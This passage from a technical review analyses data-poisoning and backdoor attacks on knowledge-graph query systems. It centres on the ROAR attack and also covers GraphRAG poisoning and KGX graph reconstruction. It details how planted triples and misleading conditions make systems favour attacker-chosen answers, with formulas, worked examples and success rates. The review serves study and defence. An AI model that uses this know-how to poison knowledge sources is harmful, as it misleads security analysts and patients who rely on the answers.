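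Retraining is the third cause. Many link predictors learn by maximising the correct entity's share of a total weight spread over all entities. Suppose the correct entity has a weight of 8 and two others have 1 each, so its share is 0.8. If training on a false triple raises one of the others to 8, the correct entity's share drops to 8/17, or about 0.47. Because triples share vectors, training on the false triple can also lower the shares of correct entities in facts that mention neither of its entities.

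### Systems that read the graph for each query

QTO scores every possible edge, giving stored edges a score of 1 and capping predicted ones at 0.9999. It then scores each candidate answer by the highest product of these scores over all possible intermediate entities. Bai and colleagues prove that every easy answer, meaning one that the stored edges imply, therefore scores 1 and every other entity scores less. In their test, QTO ranked easy answers first every time. FIT applies the same rule when it answers queries, with a cap of 0.999. Yin and colleagues prove that FIT also gives every easy answer a score of 1, provided the query has no negation.

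That guarantee also applies to false facts. A planted triple scores 1 as soon as the operator updates the table, without retraining, and a wrong answer whose whole path is stored outranks every hard answer. Gregucci, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Is Complex Query Answering Really Complex?*, found that most benchmark queries need only one predicted link, so a typical hard answer scores 1 × p, where p is the predicted link's score. If an attacker attaches a false edge to a stored first hop, the resulting wrong answer scores 1 × 1.

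Easy answers are better protected, provided the query has no negation. In such a query, "credential reset" keeps its score of 1 no matter which edges anyone adds, so part of the monotonicity of exact execution survives. Planted answers may also score 1, though, and if more than five entities tie at 1, the top five depends on how the software breaks ties. Negation removes the protection, as it does in a lookup. Adding the edge (DDoS, launch-by, Brickerbot) gives Brickerbot a score of 1 − 1 = 0 on the condition "does not launch DDoS attacks", which removes Brickerbot from the answers.

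Adding an edge can also raise the scores of other answers in QTO's table. Before capping, the method multiplies each predicted score by the number of stored answers for the same head and relation, with a minimum of 1. If the graph lists one mitigation for Mirai and an attacker adds a second, the multiplier goes from 1 to 2. If the model isn't retrained, the score of every predicted mitigation for Mirai then doubles, up to the cap, including any correct ones missing from the graph. This follows from the formula, but neither the QTO paper nor the FIT paper, which uses a similar scaling, reports a test of it.

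*Neural-Symbolic Models for Logical Queries on Knowledge Graphs* (Zhu, Galkin and colleagues, 2022) describes GNN-QE, in which each hop begins with a probability for every entity. A neural network sends signals along the stored edges for several rounds, then converts what arrives at each entity into a new probability. The network learns how much weight to give each kind of edge for the relation in question, so no stored edge has a fixed score.

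A false edge can therefore change an answer without retraining, but the size of the change is not guaranteed. The edge's relation does not have to appear in the query, because the signals travel along edges of every relation. For example, a planted triple about who wrote a piece of malware could change the predicted list of its targets. In QTO, by contrast, a triple whose relation does not occur in the query has no effect until someone retrains the link predictor.

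Stored edges completely answer every training query, so GNN-QE could learn merely to follow them and would then fail where edges are missing. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues hide some of the edges that lead to the answer during training, with a probability they tune. A lower probability should make the network rely more on stored edges, including false ones, but they varied it only to find the best accuracy. In Bai and colleagues' test, GNN-QE ranked answers supported entirely by stored edges first 88% of the time on average across queries without negation, and 72% of the time for single-link queries.

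UltraQuery shares this design and needs no training on the graph it queries. *A Foundation Model for Zero-shot Logical Query Reasoning* (2024) reports that a single model, trained on queries over one graph, beat the best previous results on 15 of 23 datasets. Unless someone fine-tunes the model on the attacked graph, a planted triple can affect its answers only at query time.

| System | When a planted triple takes effect | Score of a stored edge |
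|---|---|---|
| GQE, Query2Box | after retraining | none; the edge only shapes the vectors |
| CQD | after retraining | whatever the link predictor learned |
| GNN-QE, UltraQuery | at the next query | learned, with no fixed value |
| QTO, FIT | once the link table is updated | exactly 1 |

Some systems combine lookup of stored edges with prediction from embeddings. ENeSy, which *Neural Graph Reasoning* (2023) describes, keeps both a vector and a table of stored edges and combines them after each step. Abbasi and Heindorf's method can switch each link of a CQD query between lookup and prediction, so a false triple would affect the link immediately under lookup but only after retraining under prediction.

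Experiments have confirmed that new edges affect a model's answers without retraining, but the edges they added were true. *Inductive Logical Query Answering in Knowledge Graphs* (2022) reran training queries on graphs that had grown since training and checked whether the models found the new correct answers reachable by simple traversal. Its largest test added 500,000 entities and 5 million edges. Testing false edges would require little more than changing what is added to the graph.

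### How error builds up over several hops

Query embeddings drift even when every stored fact is true. Guu and colleagues trained models on single edges from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and from Freebase, then tested them on path queries. They measured the mean quantile, which is the average share of wrong candidates that rank below a right answer. Random guessing scores about 50%. On Freebase, the matrix model described above scored 85.3% on single missing links but 49.3% on longer paths, even though it had seen every edge of those paths in training. The problem was far smaller on WordNet, where the same model scored 96.9% on such paths.

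Their explanation is that errors cascade. Training stops improving a link once the right entity is ahead by the required margin, which leaves a gap between the computed point and the entity's true position. The next hop starts from the computed point and adds a gap of its own. If each hop adds an error of size ε and multiplies the existing error by a factor a, the total after three hops is at most

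ε (1 + a + a²)

which is 3ε for a = 1 and 4.75ε for a = 1.5. A displacement δ that an attacker causes at the first hop grows to a²δ by the third and comes on top of this. In TransE, a model that follows a relation by adding a fixed vector, a is always 1, so a shift counts the same at whichever hop it enters.

Guu and colleagues present cascading as a hypothesis, and their evidence is mixed. In one example query about Abraham Lincoln's son Tad, the quality of the intermediate results declined from hop to hop. But adding a penalty that directly shrinks the leftover gap did not improve results at any strength they tried.

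Training on whole paths rather than single edges raised the score on fully seen Freebase paths from 49.3% to 82.1%, and GQE and Query2Box later also trained on multi-hop queries. But this method may also give a false edge more influence. Guu and colleagues generated about 6.3 million training queries from 316,232 Freebase edges. Most of the queries were several hops long, so an average edge occurs in dozens of them. A planted edge would create wrong training paths at a similar rate. It is unknown whether this harm outweighs the benefit of less drift, because all their training edges came from the original data.

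Later systems avoid the drift by returning to entities after each hop. CQD and QTO start every hop from the learned vector of a named entity, so an error in position cannot carry over to the next hop, although a wrong link score still can. GNN-QE passes probabilities between hops instead of a point. It combines them with fixed fuzzy-logic rules because Zhu and colleagues expected learned substitutes for "and" and "or" to add error when chained.

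On clean graphs, adding a third hop to a two-hop query lowers accuracy by an amount that depends on the model and dataset. On FB15k-237, Bai and colleagues report that MRR fell from 11.6% to 8.0% for CQD and from 14.7% to 11.8% for GNN-QE, but only from 21.4% to 21.2% for QTO. On the older FB15k, QTO's MRR fell more, from 67.4% to 58.8%.

Yin and colleagues built FIT on the same trained link predictor as CQD. FIT's three-hop MRR on FB15k was 56.9%, against 29.7% for CQD, while the two-hop scores were almost equal. Much of CQD's loss on long chains therefore came from how it used the link scores. FIT differs from CQD in searching more thoroughly, fine-tuning the predictor on complex queries and giving stored edges a score of 1. The comparison does not isolate the effect of that last rule, which also gives a planted triple full confidence.

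## How the ROAR attack chooses false facts

ROAR stands for "Reasoning Over Adversarial Representations". False triples affect Query2Box and GQE only after retraining, so an attacker has to predict how retraining on them will change the models. Xi and colleagues split this task into four stages. The attacker builds an approximate copy of the victim's system, finds where certain vectors would have to move for the attack to succeed, searches for triples likely to move them there, and inserts those triples into the graph's sources.

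*Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version of the attack and calls the two middle stages "optimization-then-approximation". The paper uses "targeted" in its usual sense, so its targeted attacks correspond to the backdoor attacks in the 2023 version.

### A copy of the victim's system

In the first stage, the attacker collects a surrogate graph, samples queries and their answers from it, and trains a surrogate model to place each query near its answers. The trained model has a vector for every entity and a set of small neural networks, called operators, that compute a hop or an intersection. In the default experiments, the surrogate model's operators have two layers and the victim's have four.

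The 2021 work sorted attacks into 12 types by whether the attacker changes the graph, the query or both, and by whether the attacker knows the victim's entity vectors and operators. In 2023, Xi and colleagues added another criterion, how much of the graph the attacker knows.

### Why the attack moves vectors first

A triple is either in the graph or not, so an attacker cannot add part of one and see whether the answer improves. There are also too many combinations to test, because each set of added triples would require retraining the model. The cyber-threat graph has about 178,000 entities and 23 relations, so a single head entity has roughly 4 million possible triples, and the attacker can add up to 100 by default. *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024) describes the same obstacle for attacks on link prediction.

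Vectors can move by any amount, and calculus gives the direction that helps most. ROAR therefore starts by asking where the vectors should be, and leaves the triples for later. It minimises this loss:

ℓ(φ) = mean over q in Q\* of Δ(ψ(q; φ), a\*) + λ × mean over q not in Q\* of Δ(ψ(q; φ), ⟦q⟧)

Here φ stands for the vectors the attacker moves, and ψ(q; φ) is the point the surrogate computes for query q. Q\* is the set of queries that contain the trigger pattern, a\* is the vector of the target answer, ⟦q⟧ is the vector of the true answer, and Δ is a distance. The first term pulls every query with the trigger towards the target answer. The second term keeps all other queries close to their true answers, and λ sets its weight.

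As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose every vector is a single number. BusyBox is at 0, a target-by hop adds 2 and a mitigate-by hop adds 3, so the query "What mitigates the malware that targets BusyBox?" has the value 5. The target answer, "credential reset", is at 9. If BusyBox moves to 4, the query's value becomes 9, which matches the target answer.

Suppose the analyst adds a second condition whose branch also reaches 2, and the intersection averages the two branches. Moving BusyBox by s now moves the result by only s/2, so BusyBox would have to move to 8 to reach the target answer. The attacker samples queries both with and without the second condition. With squared distances, the first term is smallest when BusyBox is at 4.8, and the two queries end at 9.8 and 7.4.

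The query "Which malware targets BusyBox?" lacks the mitigation hop, so it does not contain the full trigger. It belongs in the second term, and any movement of BusyBox harms it. The best position for BusyBox drops to about 4.1 with λ = 0.1 and to about 1.8 with λ = 1. Real vectors have 300 coordinates by default, which leaves far more room to satisfy both terms. The paper's list of default settings does not include a value for λ.

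ROAR changes the embeddings of only the trigger's anchors and their neighbours, because Xi and colleagues reason that a planted fact mostly affects entities close to it. If a query neither starts from one of these entities nor has one as its answer, the optimiser cannot change its distance in the loss. The second term therefore guards against side effects of changing the embeddings of BusyBox and its neighbours, but not against effects that retraining has elsewhere in the graph.

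The 2021 version moved the anchors and the target answer, and planted facts around both. In the toy example, it could move "credential reset" down from 9 as well as BusyBox up. The 2023 paper gives no reason for dropping this approach. One drawback is that moving the target answer disturbs every query for which it is a correct answer.

If the attacker will accept any wrong answer, it keeps the protective term in the loss and subtracts the distance between the chosen queries and their true answers. Minimising the loss then increases that distance. The distance has no upper limit, so the formula has no point at which an answer counts as wrong enough.

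### From vectors back to triples

The third stage looks for triples that would make training put the vectors where the attacker wants them. The search takes each moved entity v as a head and pairs it, through every relation r, with every entity v′ that did not move. It scores each triple by its fit:

fit(v, r, v′) = −Δ(ψ_r(φ_v), φ_v′)

The formula applies relation r to the new position of v and measures how far the result is from v′. A fit near zero means the triple would look correct if v were already at its new position. Training moves vectors towards positions where the stored triples look correct, so adding such a triple should help move v to its new position and keep it there.

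ROAR scores only plausible facts, meaning those whose relation already links entities of the same two categories in the graph. For example, (DDoS, launch-by, Brickerbot) is plausible because the graph already uses launch-by to link other attacks to malware. The table uses invented distances and assumes the attacker can add at most two triples.

| Candidate | Passes the rule? | Distance | Result |
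|---|---|---|---|
| (BusyBox, target-by, credential reset) | no, a mitigation doesn't target tools | 0.1 | rejected |
| (Brickerbot, mitigate-by, credential reset) | yes | 0.3 | planted |
| (BusyBox, target-by, Emotet) | yes | 0.4 | planted |
| (BusyBox, target-by, Qakbot) | yes | 0.9 | over budget |

The Brickerbot triple is the one that would complete the backdoor under exact execution. ROAR has no rule that favours it and would plant it only if the distance happened to be small.

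ROAR sorts the remaining candidates and selects the best ones, up to the budget. This takes little compute because each candidate needs one distance calculation and no retraining. The chosen triples may still miss the intended positions, and Xi and colleagues say the attacker may have to repeat the second and third stages.

The plausibility rule checks a triple's categories but not whether the triple is true, so a planted triple could be a true fact that the graph lacks. The rule needs a graph with clear categories, such as products, vulnerabilities and mitigations. Xi and colleagues also attack a graph built from WordNet, but do not explain what counts as a category there.

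### Getting the facts into the graph

The release stage is the least developed. In the experiments, Xi and colleagues add the chosen triples directly to the victim's graph. A real attacker might have to publish a fake threat report and hope that the victim's software extracts exactly the intended triple. The paper lists this as a limitation.

Later work by some of the same researchers suggests that extraction is an obstacle to planting false facts. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRAG under Fire*, studied systems in which a language model builds a graph from documents and then answers questions with it. An existing attack that plants wrong answers in the documents succeeded on 97.4% of cyber-security questions when the system only retrieved passages, but on 68.4% when it used a graph. The language model sometimes left the planted claim out of the graph, or kept the accurate version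 when both appeared in the same text. Retrieval also favoured well-connected entities, so extraction accounts for only part of the drop.

Liang and colleagues then designed an attack for such systems that succeeded up to 98% of the time. It takes a relation that several questions share, such as "Stuxnet uses DLL Injection", and plants a false version, "Stuxnet uses Process Hollowing", in a coherent story with supporting claims. The attacker doesn't need a copy of the graph, because they can infer the relevant relations from the questions. False relations can therefore survive extraction, but nobody has shown that the triples ROAR chooses would.

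*Oracle Poisoning* (2026) targets graphs that AI agents query directly in Cypher, a database language. These queries do not use embeddings, so the attack does not need ROAR's vector search.

### What link-prediction attacks leave out

ROAR takes its basic sequence of steps from attacks on link prediction, which was still the usual target according to *RAG Safety* (2025). In *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) set out to make one chosen fact look less plausible. They calculated which change to an entity's vector would lower that fact's score fastest, then ranked possible additions and deletions by how much they should lower the score.

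*Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) describes a different way to choose false facts. Suppose a fraud-detection model predicts that Karl is affiliated with a mobster. The attacker picks a decoy, such as Karl's affiliation with harmless Bob, and plants facts that imply it. If the model has learned that affiliation is symmetric, adding the reversed triple (Bob, affiliated-with, Karl) raises the decoy's rank and so lowers the rank of the true link. The attacker has full knowledge of the victim's model.

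Neither attack was built for complex queries, so Xi and colleagues adapted both as baselines. They gave them the same trigger, target answer and budget as ROAR, and had them choose facts that bring the trigger's anchor close to the target answer. In the toy example, this pulls BusyBox towards 9, but if BusyBox reached 9, the query would land on 14, because the two hops still add 5. The adapted attacks also ignore the other branches of the query and have no term that protects other users' questions. ROAR beat both in every setting, but the adaptations were made by ROAR's own designers.

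Like ROAR's score, the 2019 score that Zhang and colleagues use for added facts rewards a triple for fitting the entity's new position, but it also penalises the triple for fitting the old one. Suppose triple A is at distance 0.3 from a perfect fit at both positions, while triple B is at 2.0 at the old position and 0.5 at the new one. ROAR ranks A higher, although training on A would not favour the new position over the old one. With equal weights, the 2019 score is 0 for A and 1.5 for B, so B ranks higher. Xi and colleagues do not test whether adding this penalty would improve ROAR.

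### Misleading evidence in the question

Xi and colleagues call the version that only plants facts ROAR-kp, for knowledge poisoning. ROAR-qm carries out the query misguiding described earlier. It first finds the vector of an extra condition that would pull the query to the target answer, then searches backwards through the graph from that answer for real conditions close to that vector. In the paper's example, the search goes from "credential reset" to Miori, malware that this measure mitigates, then to remote code execution, an attack that Miori launches. Brickerbot's author would then make Brickerbot show signs of remote code execution.

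By default, ROAR-qm adds at most two conditions to a question. The attacker chooses them separately for each question, so ROAR-qm can adapt, unlike a fixed set of false facts. But the attacker must control what the analyst observes.

ROAR-co chooses both false facts and misleading conditions. It chooses the false facts first, updates the surrogate with them, chooses misleading conditions for the updated surrogate, and repeats these steps until the choices stop changing.

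### How well the assumptions hold

ROAR depends on a surrogate graph that resembles the victim's. Xi and colleagues simulate one by deleting facts at random from the victim's graph. They report that the attack weakens sharply when the overlap falls below about 30%, or 50% for cyber threats. Random deletion favors the attacker because it spreads the gaps evenly and leaves only facts that are also in the victim's graph. A copy assembled from public sources would probably lack whole subjects, such as a company's private incident reports, and would include facts that the victim never collected.

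Even training twice on the same graph gives different vectors. In *Link Prediction or Perdition*, Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026) retrained link predictors with different random seeds, which control details such as the starting vectors and the order of the triples, and compared each entity's nearest neighbours between runs. This comparison is unaffected by harmless differences, such as a rotation of the whole space, yet the neighbours still varied greatly. ROAR's fit scores are distances in one surrogate's space, so a different seed could produce a different list of false facts. Xi and colleagues do not report how much the list changes.

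ROAR's developers attribute its ability to carry over between models to the "fairly similar behavior" of embedding methods. Findings by Méroué and colleagues cast some doubt on that explanation, although they tested link predictors, not Query2Box or GQE. An attacker could train several surrogates and plant only facts that score well in all of them.

The assumption that distant entities stay still has better support. Zhang and colleagues compared planting facts on a target entity with planting them on its neighbours. On WN18, a benchmark from WordNet, planting six facts per target directly on the target entity cut a TransE model's MRR on the target facts from 0.39 to 0.21, while planting twenty per target on neighbours cut it only to 0.32. They explain that an entity's other facts hold its vector in place, so little of the influence gets through.

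The same effect makes well-connected anchors hard to move. If 90 true facts pull a vector toward its old position and 10 false ones each pull just as hard toward a new one, a simple average moves the vector only a tenth of the way. For attacks through neighbours, Zhang and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows with the number of facts about the entities in between. ROAR's fit score does not depend on how many facts an entity has.

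In 2021, Xi and colleagues said that their experiments confirmed the assumption about distant entities, because scores on other queries barely changed. This evidence is indirect, since vectors can move without changing the rankings much. How far they move may also depend on the size of the model. *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings* (2020) made small changes to the training data of TransE models and found that embeddings that used more memory were more stable.

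ROAR also leaves the surrogate's operators unchanged while it moves the vectors, although the victim will retrain its own operators. Zhang and colleagues argue that these should change little because a relation usually appears in far more facts than an entity does, so a few additions hardly affect it. But some relations are rare. In the 2021 cyber-threat graph, the relation from attack techniques to attack patterns had only 111 facts, so an attacker who used the full budget of 100 additions on it would nearly double that number.

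ROAR also scores each false fact as if it were the only one planted. Suppose the attacker wants BusyBox at 4, and on their own, three candidate triples would put it at 4.4, 4.5 and 3.4. With a budget of two, ROAR picks the first two because they are individually closest, but together they put BusyBox at about 4.45. Replacing either with the third would put it closer to 4, at 3.9 or 3.95. Xi and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and suggest that interference between false facts explains why the combined attack did worse when they raised the budget to 200.

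## What the ROAR experiments found

ROAR chooses false facts by predicting where retraining will move the victim's vectors. To test those predictions, Xi and colleagues added the chosen facts to the victim's graph, trained the victim on it and asked it roughly 1,800 questions with the trigger and 1,800 without it. With false facts alone, the attacker's wrong answer reached the top five for 37% to 86% of the questions with the trigger, depending on the type of question, up from at most 10% before the attack.

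### Four graphs and three victims

The cyber-threat graph combines public reports of software flaws, the ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' techniques, and the US National Vulnerability Database. The medical graph links symptoms, diseases and treatments, and comes from data collected to find new uses for existing drugs. The other two graphs are benchmarks taken from Freebase and WordNet.

| Question | Graph | Facts | Victim | MRR and HIT@5 before any attack | Trigger starts from | Wrong answer the attacker wants |
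|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | cyber threats | 996,000 | Query2Box | 0.98, 1.00 | Google Chrome | bypass a restriction |
| Mitigation | cyber threats | 996,000 | Query2Box | 0.95, 0.99 | Google Chrome | download new Chrome release |
| Diagnosis | medical | 5,646,000 | GQE | 0.76, 0.87 | sore throat | cold |
| Treatment | medical | 5,646,000 | GQE | 0.71, 0.89 | sore throat | throat lozenges |
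| Freebase | Freebase | 620,000 | KG2E | 0.56, 0.70 | Doctor of Medicine | *The Communist Manifesto* |
| WordNet | WordNet | 93,000 | KG2E | 0.75, 0.89 | United Kingdom | United States |

The main experiments on the cyber-threat graph used Google Chrome as the trigger, and BusyBox was only an illustration. For each type of question, Xi and colleagues picked a wrong answer that the clean system ranked low. Some of these answers would look sensible to a user, such as throat lozenges for a sore throat. The Freebase example is absurd because it makes *The Communist Manifesto* an edition of "Doctor of Medicine".

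Each victim ran on only one kind of data, so if an attack does better on medical questions than on cyber-threat questions, the experiments don't show whether the cause is the graph or the difference between GQE and Query2Box.

Every test question joined at least two paths, so none was a single link. Xi and colleagues also removed facts relevant to the test questions before training, as is usual. This may help the attacker, because it removes some true facts from the graph but leaves the false ones.

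### How often the wrong answer reached the top five

In the backdoor attacks, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, and the table gives that answer's HIT@5 on questions with the trigger. ROAR could add up to 100 false facts to the graph, up to two misleading conditions to each question, or both. The earlier attacks are the two link-prediction attacks that Xi and colleagues adapted, also with 100 facts.

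| Question | Before | Better earlier attack | ROAR, false facts only | ROAR, misleading conditions only | ROAR, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Mitigation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Diagnosis | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Treatment | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Freebase | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| WordNet | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

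Only the column for false facts alone isolates the effect of changing the graph. Misleading conditions, which the attacker can fit to each question, worked better than false facts alone in all six cases. Adding false facts to those conditions helped the attacker fairly little, raising HIT@5 by 0.15 on Freebase, 0.10 on diagnosis questions, and 0.01 to 0.08 on the rest.

The paper's introduction gives a success rate of over 0.97 for treatment questions. This is the HIT@5 of the combined attack, so "success" means a place in the top five. The MRR shows how often the wrong answer could have come first. Suppose it came first for a share f of the questions. MRR is lowest if it came fifth in all the other successful cases, so

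MRR ≥ f + (HIT@5 − f) / 5

The combined attack had an MRR of 0.71, so the target answer came first for at most about 65% of the questions. With false facts alone, the MRR was 0.59, and throat lozenges appeared in the top five for 86% of the questions but came first for at most 52%. A user who reads the whole list may still find the true treatment on it, but the paper does not report where the true answers ranked during the backdoor attacks.

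The choice of facts mattered much more than their number. The weaker of the two earlier attacks also planted 100 facts, but it left the wrong answer's HIT@5 unchanged on all four cyber-threat and medical question types and raised it by 0.09 on Freebase and 0.16 on WordNet. The paper does not test 100 randomly chosen facts, which would have been a useful control.

In the 2021 version of the work, Xi and colleagues attacked Query2Box on a cyber-threat graph, with Android as the trigger's anchor and a minor Android flaw as the wrong answer. They scored the top five answers with NDCG@5, which gives more credit to answers ranked higher. False facts alone raised the score from 0 to 0.57 on vulnerability questions and from 0 to 0.33 on mitigation questions.

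In that experiment, misleading conditions alone could not produce the chosen answer. This is probably because the 2021 method looked for conditions near the true answer, while the 2023 method searches from the wrong answer.

### Pushing the true answer down

When the attacker's goal is to cause any wrong answer, success is measured by how far the true answer falls in the ranking. The next table gives the true answer's HIT@5, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

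| Question | Before | Better earlier attack | ROAR, false facts only | ROAR, misleading conditions only | ROAR, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Mitigation | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Diagnosis | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Treatment | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Freebase | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| WordNet | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

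False facts alone did less damage here than the backdoor results might suggest. In four of the six cases, the true answer stayed in the top five for more than half of the questions. Adding misleading conditions did much more damage, especially on the cyber-threat graph.

HIT@5 doesn't capture all of the damage, though. On mitigation questions, false facts cut the true answer's MRR from 0.72 to 0.29. By a calculation like the earlier one, the true answer ranked first for at least half of these questions before the attack and for at most 21% afterwards. It often stayed in the top five but no longer ranked first, so the attack would do more harm to a system that returns only one answer than to one that shows five.

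Treatment questions were the easiest to attack when the attacker wanted a specific wrong answer, and the hardest when any wrong answer would do. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the medical graph, where most treatments are linked to many diagnoses.

### Harm to other questions

False facts did little harm to questions without the trigger. Across both kinds of attack and all six question types, average MRR fell by at most 0.05 and HIT@5 by at most 0.04. The earlier attacks lowered MRR by up to 0.12 and HIT@5 by up to 0.11, and were less effective. In 2021, Xi and colleagues found losses of no more than 0.02 on the cyber-threat graph.

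These averages could hide a large drop in accuracy on a small group of questions. Suppose that 50 of the 1,800 questions without the trigger concern Chrome or something closely linked to it, and that the victim answered all of them correctly before the attack. If the attack made it answer all 50 wrongly, HIT@5 would fall by less than 0.03. ROAR moves the vectors of the anchor and its neighbours, so it is most likely to affect questions about these entities, but the paper does not score them separately.

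### What the attacker has to know

ROAR needs a surrogate graph that shares at least about 30% of the real graph's facts, or 50% for cyber threats. On Freebase, reducing the overlap from 100% to 50% lowered the backdoor attack's HIT@5 by less than 0.15, but below 30% overlap, HIT@5 for the version that uses only false facts fell by more than 0.39.

An attacker might obtain such a copy by querying the victim. *All Your Knowledge Belongs to Us* (Xi, 2025) presents KGX, a method for reconstructing a private part of a graph even when the operator removes every private entity from the answers. KGX sends chain queries that start and end at public entities but may pass through private ones. If the expected end point is returned with high confidence, the chain probably exists. KGX then merges overlapping chains into a larger graph.

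KGX recovered 90% of 113,749 private facts about software vulnerabilities with 500,000 queries to a Query2Box system, and 82% of the facts it produced were correct. On part of Google's own knowledge graph, it recovered 61% of the private facts with one million queries, and 85% of the facts it produced were correct. Google allows 100,000 free queries a day, so one million would take ten days. In both tests, the attacker already had half of the public facts.

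These recovery rates are higher than the overlap at which ROAR starts to fail, so keeping part of a graph private may give little protection. But Xi did not run ROAR on a recovered graph. KGX also cannot name the private entities. For example, it might find that an unnamed flaw affects Chrome and has a certain mitigation, which is less useful to an attacker than the named facts in ROAR's surrogates.

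The attacker also has to guess what kind of model the victim uses. To see how much a wrong guess matters, Xi and colleagues used a GQE surrogate to attack Query2Box on the cyber-threat graph and a Query2Box surrogate to attack GQE on the medical graph. The table shows how much each backdoor attack raised the wrong answer's HIT@5.

| Question | False facts only, same type of model | False facts only, different type | Both methods, same type | Both methods, different type |
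|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Mitigation | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Diagnosis | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Treatment | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.59 |

Xi and colleagues conclude that ROAR transfers between models, especially the versions with misleading conditions, but this overstates how well false facts alone transfer. With false facts alone, the attack kept two thirds of its effect on treatment questions but only 28% on vulnerability questions. When the attacker would accept any wrong answer, using a different type of surrogate cut the damage from false facts by at least half.

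The surrogate's size matters much less than its type. In 2021, Xi and colleagues kept the model type but changed the number of coordinates and network layers. On vulnerability questions, NDCG@5 for false facts alone fell only from 0.57 to 0.55 or 0.56.

GQE and Query2Box are also closely related methods. Nobody appears to have tested whether facts chosen by ROAR would cause wrong answers in systems that score each link separately or read the graph for every query.

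### Questions that pass through a missing entity

Analysts often ask about threats that the graph does not yet contain. To imitate this, Xi and colleagues removed a quarter of the vulnerabilities and diagnoses, then asked for mitigations and treatments that depended on them. A lookup cannot follow a path through a missing entity, but an embedding system can estimate where the path would lead. Before the attack, the system ranked the true answer in its top five for 78% of the mitigation questions and 70% of the treatment questions.

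False facts alone raised the wrong answer's HIT@5 by 0.50 on these mitigation questions, compared with 0.55 when no entities were missing. On treatment questions, it rose by 0.61, compared with 0.76. The attack therefore kept most of its effect even though the entity in the middle of the path was missing. Xi and colleagues suggest this is because similar vulnerabilities tend to share mitigations, so a shift learned from one carries over to another.

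### Whether one false edge is enough

One false triple can be enough to add a wrong answer under exact execution, in QTO, and in FIT. ROAR's results do not show that the same is true of query embeddings, because the default budget was 100 facts and the smallest that Xi and colleagues discuss is 50.

The ROAR budget tests varied the number of false facts and misleading conditions together. The combined attack nearly reached its best results with 50 to 100 false facts and one or two conditions per question. At 200 false facts, the backdoor attacks became less effective. In 2021, Xi and colleagues found that the chosen answer never reached the top five without false facts, but 50 of them and one misleading condition raised NDCG@5 above 0.5.

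The effect of adding fewer than 50 facts is unknown. The first few might account for most of the wrong answer's rise, or it might barely rise until dozens have been added. Running ROAR with budgets of 1, 5 and 20 would settle this for the systems in the paper. Ideally, each budget would be tested with several retrainings, because a single fact's effect could be smaller than the variation between training runs.

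ROAR's 100 false facts make up about 0.002% of the medical graph, 0.01% of the cyber-threat graph, 0.016% of Freebase and 0.11% of WordNet. Because ROAR plants them all on the trigger's anchor and its neighbours, the more relevant comparison is with the true facts about those entities. Each fact involves two entities, so the average entity appears in about 133 facts in the medical graph, 11 in the cyber-threat graph and 5 in WordNet. Around an average WordNet entity, 100 false facts would greatly outnumber the true ones. Google Chrome and sore throat probably have more facts than average, but the paper does not report how many.

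The 2021 results suggest that even hundreds of facts may not be enough for some tasks. Xi and colleagues raised the attacker's budget to 400 facts on a dense graph of drugs, diseases and genes. The questions asked which relation links two given entities, and the attacker tried to make a particular wrong relation rank first. Using only false facts, the attacker succeeded on 10% of drug–disease questions and 7% of drug–gene questions. The graph's density cannot fully explain these low rates, because 100 facts had a large effect on the 2023 medical graph, which comes from the same source and is about as dense. The 2021 task was different, and making an answer rank first is harder than getting it into the top five.

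### Older victims, few triggers and no replication

The three attacked models, KG2E (2015), GQE (2018) and Query2Box (2020), are older designs. In most experiments, Xi and colleagues used one trigger and one wrong answer for each type of question, and they tried other triggers only on the cyber-threat graph. With about 1,800 test questions per type, the results should depend little on which questions they sampled, but could depend much more on the choice of anchor or wrong answer. The paper also gives no margins of error across repeated training runs.

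Taking the surrogate graphs from the victim's own graph also gave the attacker an advantage. Xi and colleagues acknowledge that the size, connectivity and skew of particular graphs may have influenced their findings.

Searches of preprints from 2023 to 2026 found no independent replication of ROAR and no poisoning attack on newer systems for complex queries, such as QTO, GNN-QE and UltraQuery. The evidence that false facts can mislead embedding-based answers to complex queries therefore comes almost entirely from one group of researchers.

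Later attacks mostly target other systems. *Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024) covers graph embeddings but not complex queries. *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA* (2026) changes the question instead of the graph.

*RAG Safety* describes an attack on language models that retrieve facts from a graph. The attack follows a chain of real facts from the entity in the question up to the last hop, then adds a false triple that completes the chain with a wrong answer. The attacker can add a fixed number of triples for each wrong answer. Liang and colleagues describe another attack, which targets relations that several questions share. Neither attack has to predict how retraining will move a vector, which is the hardest part of ROAR.

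## Deleted facts, vandalism and random errors in knowledge graphs

ROAR only adds facts, and it attacks systems that answer from embeddings. *LoSA* (Pokharel, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) instead studied an attacker who deletes facts from a graph that the system searches directly. The target was MST5, which translates a question into the query language SPARQL and runs the query on DBpedia or Wikidata. Because MST5 looks up stored triples, a deletion takes effect at once. DBpedia extracts its facts automatically from Wikipedia, while volunteers and their bots edit Wikidata directly.

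### Deleting the facts next to the answer

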